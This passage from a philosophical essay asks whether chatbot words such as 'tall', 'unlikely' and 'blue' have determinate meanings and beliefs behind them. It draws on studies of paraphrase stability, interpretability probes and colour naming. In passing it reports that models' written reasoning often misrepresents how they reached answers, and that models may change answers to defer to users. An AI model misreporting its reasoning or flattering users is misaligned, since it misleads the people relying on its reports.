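The frequency of an answer is also a poor measure of confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that it will rain doesn't say "no" three times out of ten when people ask her whether it will. The model does so because of how the program draws its tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the more probable token. If p is the model's probability for "tall" and there are only two possible answers, the probability of drawing "tall" at temperature T is:

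> p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

At a temperature of 1, the probability that the model answers "tall" is p, or 0.7. At 0.5 it is about 0.84, and at 2 it is about 0.60. As the temperature approaches zero, the model answers "tall" nearly every time. The program applies the temperature after the network has done its computation, so it can't change how confident the network was.

A better test would be to offer the model bets. If its confidence that the boy is tall is 0.7, it should choose a prize it wins if he is tall over a 60% chance of the same prize, but choose an 80% chance over that bet. But someone would have to judge whether the boy is tall. If a panel of parents did, the model would be betting that the panel will call him tall, which is a different proposition from his being tall.

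Alternatively, the model might use a different threshold each time. Suppose there are ten equally likely thresholds, from 110 to 119 cm. A boy of 116 cm reaches seven of them, which would explain the 70 answers. With these thresholds, questions that mention two boys, one 114 cm and the other 118 cm, would give the results in the middle column. The last column shows the results if the model judged each boy separately, with the same overall chances of calling him tall.

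| Answer about the two boys | One shifting threshold | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Both are tall | 50% | 45% |
| Only the boy of 118 cm is tall | 40% | 45% |
| Neither is tall | 10% | 5% |
| Only the boy of 114 cm is tall | Never | 5% |

If the model sometimes calls the shorter boy tall and the taller one not tall, a shifting threshold can't fully explain its answers. If it never does, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first answer is in the model's context when it produces the second, and the model may only be staying consistent with what it has already written.

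Any threshold inside the model could differ between the 100 conversations only after the program draws the first token. Until then, the model has the same weights and processes the same words, so its internal state is the same each time. If the first token is the answer, no difference in threshold can have affected it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, it may state in one conversation that boys above 115 cm are tall and in another that boys above 118 cm are. Its answers then depend on different thresholds, and its text shows which one it used.

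The remaining reading is that the model has no belief about whether the boy is tall. Chalmers discusses questions on which a model gives no stable verdict, and compares them to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, in which a person has no definite belief but perhaps different beliefs in different contexts. Sita might also call a 116 cm boy tall on one day and not on another, so unstable answers about a borderline case are weak evidence that a model differs from people. The same 70/30 split in answers about a 130 cm boy would be much stronger evidence.

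The three readings attribute different states to the model, but "tall" means much the same thing in its answers on all three. The question supplies the comparison class, and English doesn't fix a threshold. The model makes the meaning more precise only if it states one.

### Whether a model's answers hold up

If another wording of the question produced 20 answers of "tall" instead of 70, no single confidence or range of thresholds would explain both results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four datasets of factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases that preserved each question's meaning. Even with random sampling switched off, the models often answered a question correctly in its original wording and incorrectly in a paraphrase, and in many cases they answered only the paraphrase correctly. So randomness doesn't explain all of the instability.

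*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) measured how much the probabilities that small open models gave to multiple-choice answers changed across paraphrases. It used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they move apart. For a question with two possible answers, a change from 70% to 50% gives about 0.08, and a change from 90% to 20% gives about 1.15. Some models that had only been pretrained stayed below 0.15, while the Dolly models, which were further trained to follow instructions, exceeded 1.0.

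A small divergence needn't mean that a model has a settled view, because a model that gives all the answers about the same probability will also show little divergence. In fact, the correlation between a model's probabilities for different paraphrases averaged less than 0.2 for every model but one. The paper concludes that the models treat sentences with the same meaning as unrelated inputs. That may be true of these models, but it may not be true of the much larger ones behind current chatbots.

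*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a belief's stability as how well it persists across the model's wider system of beliefs, which comes closer to what people mean by holding a belief. A model might consider two statements equally probable but hold one much more firmly. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median stability was 0.88 for beliefs about where cities are, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for which conditions a drug treats. The experimenters also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that a model considered about equally probable, the less stable ones shifted more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

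This is good evidence that a probability alone doesn't capture how firmly a model holds a belief. The models were also less stable about definitions than about cities, and a model that isn't stable about what a word means is unlikely to be stable about what it applies to. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) connects stability with familiarity, so a model's beliefs about a boy it has only just read about may be less stable. But a model that changes its answer when challenged may only be deferring to the user, as people sometimes do, so these experiments measure what a model will say more directly than what it believes.

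A chatbot's explanations of its own words are less useful for working out what it meant if its answers depend on how a question is worded. After calling someone tall, it might answer "yes" to "Did you mean tall for his age?" and also to "Did you mean tall for a human being?" Those answers can't help an interpreter choose between the two readings unless the rest of the conversation shows which answer to trust.

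### Whether internal states track the truth

A model's answers might vary with the wording even if one of its internal states reliably tracked whether a statement was true. Researchers look for such states with probes, which are small programs trained to predict a fact from a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a 2023 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could then predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares held a black piece, a white piece or no piece, with an error rate of 1.7%.

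A probe might find a pattern that the model never uses. To rule this out, the experimenters changed the activations so that the probe classified a black piece on the square e4 as white. Chalmers reports that the model then made moves that suited a white piece there. The state therefore carried information about the board and guided the model's moves, much as a player's belief about the board would.

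Other experiments found states narrower than human beliefs. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It even produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But as Chalmers notes, the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome would use that belief whether the topic was the tower or Rome.

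It is harder to show that a model distinguishes true statements from false ones in general, and that this distinction affects what it writes. Goldstein and Levinstein cite two teams that claimed in 2023 to have found such a distinction. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that those studies were flawed, and the question remains open. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) argues that models don't internally represent propositions as things that can be true or false, and that this is why they make up facts. According to the paper, models represent meaning at the level of tokens, whereas only sentences or propositions are true or false. But the Othello model, which also learned only from tokens, developed states that correspond to propositions such as "There is a black piece on e4". Making up facts isn't decisive evidence either, because a system can represent propositions and still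 get many of them wrong.

Even an excellent probe would have trouble with "tall". Researchers can correctly label the squares of an Othello board, which have definite colours, but they can't do this for a boy of 116 cm. A probe trained only on clear cases would still put a boundary somewhere between them, but the boundary's position would depend partly on the examples chosen. A probe is more likely to reveal the comparison class, for instance by showing whether a state depends on a boy's height alone or on his height relative to his age.

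### A log of a system's attitudes

Chalmers wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. Researchers need to know which proposition is involved as well as which concepts are active, because the concepts of killing and of humans would be active both in a plan to kill humans and in a decision not to. They also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, since believing that a disaster has happened is very different from wanting it to happen.

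The long-term aim is a thought log, a running list of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move and then makes it. Lewis suggested a format for such entries in 1974, in which Karl believes or desires, to a certain degree and at a certain time, the proposition that a given sentence expresses in a given context. A complete log would be endless, because anyone who believes one thing is also disposed to believe that it or something else is true. The log could therefore include only active attitudes, or only the most important ones.

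Chalmers expects this to take decades. One current method, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a model's activations down into millions of features that no one has to specify beforehand. Researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of the chatbot Claude, and when they amplified it, Claude talked obsessively about the bridge. But these features mostly correspond to concepts rather than whole propositions. The reasoning that many models write out before answering does consist of sentences, but it often misrepresents how the models reached their answers. To avoid the dispute over whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers extends the notion of a propositional attitude so that even a thermostat counts as representing the temperature and having the goal of changing it.

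*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that there may be no unique log to discover. Incompatible sets of beliefs and desires might satisfy all the constraints on interpretation equally well, so the log's contents would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. The paper concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or defend constraints strict enough to select one set of attitudes.

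The objection depends on interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is just to be assigned it by the best interpretation. Without that view, evidence that fits several logs establishes only underdetermination, not indeterminacy. Chalmers isn't committed to interpretationism. He agrees that theories based on how a system uses its states often leave indeterminacies, but he notes that many theorists now also consider what information the states carry. For example, a state that varies with Malik's height for his age is a better candidate for the belief that he is tall for a five-year-old boy than for the belief that he is tall for a human being.

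Some differences between logs would also be harmless. If two logs differed only over the threshold for "tall", a better log could leave the threshold out, as we do when we report Sita's belief. The objection has more force if Malik is "tall for a boy of five" in one log and "tall for a human being" in the other, because we would then expect different behaviour from the model when someone corrects Malik's age. But the model's response to the correction could then be evidence for one of the logs. If no behaviour or internal state would ever favour either log, the right entry would leave the comparison class open, because there would be nothing about it to record.

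### Whether the model believes anything

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that models represent the world, but they are undecided on whether models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act. They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have them. Coding agents are the best evidence for that claim, because they make plans, test their programs and try something else when a test fails. But users give these agents their goals, and several sources, such as training and hidden instructions, shape their behaviour without any clear order of priority.

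In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. They say people are excellent at detecting minds, since hardly anyone mistakes a pavement for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object. People who talk to ChatGPT judge that it understands and answers their questions, and Cappelen and Dever take this as strong evidence that it does. They then argue that something that answers questions normally knows things, and that something that knows things normally has beliefs. Similar steps lead them to desires and intentions. They don't claim that talking like a person is all there is to having a mind. They compare the evidence to seeing Jones standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand. It is reasonable to conclude that he is the murderer, even though he might be innocent.

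The weakest premise is that people are good at detecting minds. They acquired their good record with other people, animals and inanimate objects, almost none of which had been trained to write as people do, so their judgments about language models may be less reliable. Cappelen and Dever reply that people soon noticed that ELIZA had no mind, but ELIZA was a much easier case. They are more convincing when they warn against treating a model's mistakes as proof that it has no mind, since children also give irrelevant and inconsistent answers and nobody concludes from this that they have no beliefs.

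Even if Cappelen and Dever are right that chatbots have beliefs, a chatbot's beliefs would leave its thresholds as open as Sita's. Those beliefs could supply a comparison class, but only if they have one themselves. If Cappelen and Dever are wrong, the chatbot's words may still mean what they mean in English.

### Contents that people can't express

English speakers can describe the candidate contents discussed so far. Cappelen and Dever speculate that an AI system might also have alien contents, which people don't have and perhaps couldn't acquire. They imagine an AI system searching medical records, weather reports and traffic data to find out why life expectancy is falling in a community. The system finds a crucial factor that links some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. This factor doesn't fit any existing category, such as disease or violence.

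Cappelen and Dever find a possible sign of alien content in a 2023 study that used GPT-4 to describe what activates individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. One neuron responded to expressions of certainty, such as "beyond a shadow of a doubt". Another seemed to respond to truth, skin or sun. It might represent something people have no concept for. The neuron may instead contribute to several unrelated tasks, or GPT-4 may have described it badly. They don't claim that the study shows alien content.

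Eklund is less interested in languages with words for unfamiliar properties, since those words still stand for properties, than in languages whose sentences have a different structure from ours. He discusses an example from the philosopher Agustín Rayo, in which a sentence is a string of symbols of the same type. Together the symbols pick out a set of possible worlds, somewhat as coordinates pick out a place, but none of them names or describes an object. If propositions are sets of worlds, such a sentence could express the same proposition as "The scarf is blue". If propositions consist of objects and properties, it is unclear whether the sentence expresses any proposition. Eklund also warns that a language may look stranger than it is. For example, "Mortal senile wise" might mean in some language that something is mortal, senile and wise.

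More radically, a system's sentences might have no truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever suggest that they could instead express constraints on probabilities. "Malik is tall", for example, might work only as an instruction to consider greater heights more probable. Eklund doesn't find the lack of truth conditions very strange in itself, because expressivists already say something similar about parts of human language. He would find it stranger if sentences described the world much as ours do but had no truth conditions. If "tall" did work like an instruction, it would be a mistake to ask which proposition the chatbot's statement expressed. But if the English word itself worked this way, the same would be true of Sita's statement.

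People might be able to communicate with such a system without sharing its contents. Cappelen and Dever note that "Ouch" expresses pain without reporting it, yet a listener can treat it as if it meant "I am in pain" and respond sensibly. People could also introduce a new word, such as "gloobish", for whatever property makes a system's red light flash. They could then talk about the property without understanding it any better. Chalmers likewise expects that some entries in a thought log may need a new notation.

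None of this gives much reason to include alien contents among the propositions that "The scarf is blue" might express. Eklund thinks it may well be most reasonable to hold that a model's sentences mean the same as ours, though he considers the possibility that they lack the structure of ours because the model may process them very differently. The state that leads a speaker to say something can also be richer than what she says. When Sita looks at a scarf, she sees an exact shade she has no word for, but says only that it is blue. In the same way, a state with alien content might lead a chatbot to write an English sentence with its ordinary meaning. Alien contents are a more serious possibility if AI systems develop a language of their own, because its words wouldn't have a history of human use to limit what they could mean.

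## What measurements of models' colour and degree words show

However strange a chatbot's internal states may be, researchers can measure how it uses ordinary English words. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot, many times for each height, whether a five-year-old boy of that height is tall. It will almost never answer "yes" for the shortest boys and will almost always do so for the tallest. A logistic curve often describes such results well:

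> share of "yes" answers at height h = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(h − m)))

Here m is the midpoint, the height at which half the answers are "yes", and k is the steepness. The distance between the heights with 10% and 90% "yes" answers is about 4.4/k, which can serve as the curve's width. If m is 114 cm and k is 0.55, the share rises from 10% at 110 cm to 90% at 118 cm, a width of 8 cm. (These figures are invented.)

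When a researcher mentions a boy's age but asks only whether he is tall, the midpoint can reveal which comparison class the chatbot is using. If it compares him with other boys his age, the midpoint will be much higher for nine-year-olds than for five-year-olds. If it compares him with people in general, the midpoint will be around 170 cm for both.

The width is harder to interpret. It might reflect the vagueness of "tall", since English allows any threshold within a certain range, or uncertainty about facts such as how tall five-year-old boys usually are. The researcher could test this by stating the boys' average height and its spread in the question. If the curve became narrower, uncertainty about these facts probably caused part of the width.

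The sampling temperature also affects the width. At temperature T, the probability of drawing "tall" follows a logistic curve with the same midpoint as this one but a steepness of k/T. If the width is 8 cm at a temperature of 1, it is 16 cm at a temperature of 2, and it shrinks towards zero as the temperature does. The researcher could therefore produce any width by changing the temperature, which has nothing to do with the meaning of "tall".

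Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids this problem, but it may not show whether the writers the model learned from disagreed with one another or were each unsure. If the model learned from nine writers, each with a sharp threshold at a different height from 110 to 118 cm, its curve could look much the same as if it had learned from nine writers who all hesitated over the same boys.

### Hesitation and disagreement

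Letting people give answers between yes and no can help distinguish hesitation from disagreement. In *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021) asked people questions such as "Is it sunny?" about photographs and had them answer with a slider. People generally agreed about which photographs called for an answer near the middle. This suggests that they were hesitating over the same cases rather than applying different sharp boundaries, although the experimenters had excluded anyone who often disagreed with the majority.

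LXMERT, a 2019 model that answers questions about images, usually put nearly all its probability on either "yes" or "no", even though its vocabulary included "partly cloudy". On one set of photographs, its accuracy for "sunny" was 99.67% when people agreed unanimously and 69.78% when they didn't. A logistic curve fitted LXMERT's ratings no better than it fitted random numbers, but it fitted people's ratings far better. However, the experimenters had ordered the photographs by people's average ratings, so the human curve was bound to rise steadily.

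LXMERT's confidence doesn't show that "sunny" had a precise meaning in its answers. Its training examples were labelled only "yes" or "no", which did little to encourage uncertain responses. LXMERT is also much older than current chatbots, so the experiment is more useful as an example of how to study borderline cases than as evidence of how models handle them now.

### Ten words and five numbers

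Some models have to act on degree words. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide architects' working time between three tasks. Each instruction called for more time on innovation and gave the degree of increase with one of ten words, from "slightly" and "somewhat" up to "drastically". The experiment had 6,620 runs, half at a temperature of 0 and half at 0.7.

At a temperature of 0, the ten words produced only five median allocations. With "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", Haiku assigned 50% of the time to innovation in every run. "Drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%. "Moderately" led to only 45%, perhaps because Haiku interpreted it as advice to be moderate. At the higher temperature, the answers varied more, but the overall pattern was the same.

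These instructions didn't include how much time the architects already spent on innovation. Without that figure, nobody can work out how much "slightly more" is, so 50% may have been a default answer rather than Haiku's interpretation of four different words. Tabach suggests testing this with an instruction that contains no degree word.

Other instructions gave the current share, which usually affected the result more than the choice of word did. When the share started at 0% or 5%, stronger words led to shares about 40 percentage points higher than weaker words did. When it started at 75%, all ten words led to a median of 80%. At 89%, Haiku never acted on "considerably", "substantially" or "significantly", but it usually raised the share to about 91% when the instruction used "drastically".

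This dependence on the starting point isn't evidence of indeterminacy. "Slightly more" needs a starting point, just as "tall" needs a comparison class, and a sensible person would also make a smaller change when there was less room for one. The fact that Haiku always chose 50% also doesn't show that "slightly" had a precise meaning, because the task required one number. Someone who turns a radiator up slightly also has to stop at an exact point, although the word doesn't specify where.

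Tabach tested only one model, in one invented task, with instructions to increase something. No people did the task, so it is unknown whether people would distinguish the four weak words. Tabach also ranked the ten words without checking the ranking with English speakers.

Few studies seem to have measured where "tall" or "expensive" begins for current models and compared the results with a human baseline. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) comes fairly close, comparing models with 40 people on scales from 0 to 100, such as cheap to expensive and hot to cold. But a model and a person could both place a restaurant at 70 on the cheap-to-expensive scale and still disagree about whether it was expensive.

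### Words for quantities and chances

Quantity words allow a more direct comparison. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the middle half of the data for "many" lay between 40% and 80% for humans, and between 30% and 50% for models that reason before answering. The human range includes disagreements between people, whereas asking a few models repeatedly is more like asking the same few people repeatedly, so the narrower range doesn't show that the models' "many" is more definite.

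Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of eleven probability expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others somewhat higher numbers. A reader who sees "unlikely" in a chatbot's reply may therefore imagine a lower probability than the chatbot would give if asked for a number.

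Models and people differed most on "possible", which models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human average is misleading because people's answers form two clusters, one near zero and one near 50, as one would expect if some people took "possible" to mean "not ruled out" and others took it to mean "might well happen". A single curve with a midpoint and a width would hide this split. When Petridis and colleagues also asked for explanations, several of the more capable models gave more varied answers for "possible", but the experiment was too small to show whether those answers formed two clusters.

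Asking for explanations usually made a model's answers more consistent, but there were exceptions. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability near zero, sometimes 50%, and once 90% after reversing the scale. Vagueness doesn't explain this spread, since "impossible" is about as clear as a probability word can be.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a suitable expression, and separately asked what number that expression represented. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7, slightly worse than the 25 points that always answering 50 would give. Some error is unavoidable for a model that uses only a few expressions, because it has to use the same one for a range of numbers. But GPT-5.5 returned 15 different numbers, which with ideal use would have allowed an average error of only 1.7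 points.

If a model's words get their meaning from the language community, "unlikely" keeps its ordinary meaning even when the model uses it inconsistently, and the model is just a poor source of information about probabilities. If its words get their meaning from its own use, that inconsistency makes it harder to say that "unlikely" has any particular meaning in its output.

### Naming colours from numbers and from images

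Researchers can describe a colour to a text-only model by giving the amounts of red, green and blue light a screen would mix to show it. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked 39 models, some text-only and some able to take images, to name 330 standard colour samples using a list of English colour words. Gemini 2.0 and the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 came close to the boundaries English speakers draw between colours, but many others didn't, including a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3.

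Among models that accept both text and images, seeing the colours helped smaller models name them but did not help larger ones, and sometimes made naming worse. All the models had trouble with CIELAB, a coordinate system that matches the differences people see better than screen colour codes do, probably because the training text contains many more screen colour codes than CIELAB coordinates. Good naming from numbers may therefore show that a model has learned which words go with which codes, but not much about how it would describe a scarf in a photograph.

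Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models of modest size on images of plain colours. The models' names matched people's for 83% to 100% of 111 typical colours. On the full set of 330 colours, their names matched those from two mathematical models of human naming 64% to 83% of the time. The full set includes shades like turquoise, which can have more than one name in English, so some of the apparent mistakes may be borderline cases.

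They also showed each model 957 colours, 100 times each, and let it choose its own words. GLM4.1V called a wide range of shades "blue", while Qwen2.5 divided them into "light blue", "blue" and "dark blue". Qwen2.5 was much less likely to give a colour the same name every time. But a model that calls a scarf "blue" on one run and "light blue" on another hasn't contradicted itself, and may not have changed its boundary for blue.

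*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into vectors, with a description of colour categories based on a survey of 2,496 people. The description lets a colour belong to several categories to different degrees, as turquoise belongs partly to blue and partly to green. Two encoders trained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures matched this structure best, with correlations of about 0.67. The other nine, which included encoders trained to match pictures with captions, reached 0.58 at most. The caption-trained encoders were better at distinguishing the colour of the main object from that of the background, which helps a chatbot say that a scarf, rather than the wall behind it, is blue. But if an encoder loses the gradual transition between blue and green, a sharp boundary in the chatbot's answers may come from the encoder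 rather than from the meaning of "blue" in the chatbot's language.

A model may also favour certain colours regardless of the word. Alabau-Bosque (2026), in *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, gave models nonsense words in a word-colour matching game. The models' errors with real words often reflected the same colour preferences as their responses to nonsense words, so a wrong colour choice isn't always evidence of what a model's colour word means.

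### Whether blue and green could change places

Quine's argument left open whether "blue" and "green" could swap meanings in a text-only chatbot's language. This resembles the old philosophical puzzle of colour inversion, in which one person sees green wherever another sees red, but both use the same words. Whether anyone would notice such a swap depends on how similar the colours are to one another.

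If four hues are equally spaced around a circle in the order red, yellow, green and blue, neighbours are equally similar, and so are the two pairs of opposites. A mapping that preserves these similarities can send red to any of the four places. Green must then go to the opposite place, yellow can take either of the remaining two, and blue takes the last. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 mappings: four rotations, including the one that leaves every hue in place, and four reflections. Similarity alone doesn't determine which of the eight is correct.

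Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of each pair from 0 to 7, and all six ratings differ. The table uses invented ratings to show what happens if someone swaps green and blue.

| Pair | Rating | Rating after exchanging green and blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 4 | 4 |
| Red and green | 6 | 5 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 6 |
| Yellow and green | 3 | 7 |
| Yellow and blue | 7 | 3 |
| Green and blue | 4.5 | 4.5 |

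Four of the six ratings change, so the exchange no longer fits. Only the mapping that leaves every colour in place fits. No two pairs have the same rating, so a mapping that preserves the ratings must send each pair to itself. Red is the only colour in both the red–yellow and red–green pairs, so it must stay in place, and the same reasoning applies to the other three colours.

Human colour similarities appear to be irregular enough for colours to be matched by those similarities alone, at least roughly. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023), Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues collected dissimilarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision. They asked GPT-4 to rate the same colours from their screen codes. An algorithm then looked for the best match between the two sets of ratings, without labels showing which colours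 were which. It paired 85 of the 93 colours correctly for GPT-4, compared with 11 for GPT-3.5 and about one expected by chance.

GPT-4 wasn't simply calculating distances from the codes, because ratings calculated that way matched people's for only five colours. But the codes themselves contain information about colour, and GPT-4 may also have learned from images, so this isn't a clean test of what a model can learn from words alone. The match between GPT-4's ratings and people's also doesn't show where "blue" ends. Exchanging two neighbouring shades of turquoise would change the ratings very little, and both sets would be the same wherever blue ended.

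Probability words have a simpler inversion, because a straight scale can only be reversed. Reversal replaces each number x with 100 − x, so it would exactly swap "likely" and "unlikely" if their averages summed to 100. In the experiment by Petridis and colleagues, the two averages sum to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, so reversal would fit the models' numbers better than people's. Some models did reverse the scale in preliminary tests. The experimenters tried to prevent this by stating that 100 meant the event would definitely happen, which can't be inferred from the spacing of the words.

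### Newman's objection

Even if only one mapping preserves the similarities between colours, this doesn't show that a model's words are about colours. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. He pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure, if we are free to choose the relations between them.

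We could pair 93 boys with the 93 colours and call two boys "close" whenever their colours are similar. The boys would then have the same structure as the colours. Putnam's model-theoretic argument uses the same freedom to reinterpret words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses whether structure could give a model's states content about the world, citing Newman's paper.

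One reply to Newman's objection is that we aren't free to choose the relations. Kawakita and colleagues decided to compare ratings of dissimilarity before they knew the results, so the match between GPT-4's ratings and people's was a real discovery. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) finds that models' representations of words resemble patterns of human brain activity, and argues that the objection doesn't apply to this resemblance. Lewis's requirement that relations be natural would also exclude the boys, since being "close" in this sense isn't a real similarity between them.

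This reply shows that a match can be informative, but it doesn't show what the match is about. Different subjects can share a structure without any artificial definitions. Musical notes, like colours, form a circle, because notes an octave apart sound alike.

What causes people or models to use a word can show whether it refers to a colour or a note. If a chatbot takes images, a researcher can change a scarf in a photograph from blue to green, keep its brightness and pattern the same, and see whether the chatbot's answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on the colour in the picture. A text-only model is connected to colours less directly, through people who looked at blue things and wrote about them. This connection would also distinguish English from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English*, even if speakers of the two languages produced identical text, because different things would have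 led them to write "blue".

Lewis's answer to Putnam also applies to the objection Putnam would make here, that "cause" itself needs interpreting. A harder problem is that causes don't determine where blue ends and green begins. Near the border, the same light leads some people to say "blue" and others "green", and a model trained on what they wrote has causal connections to both groups.
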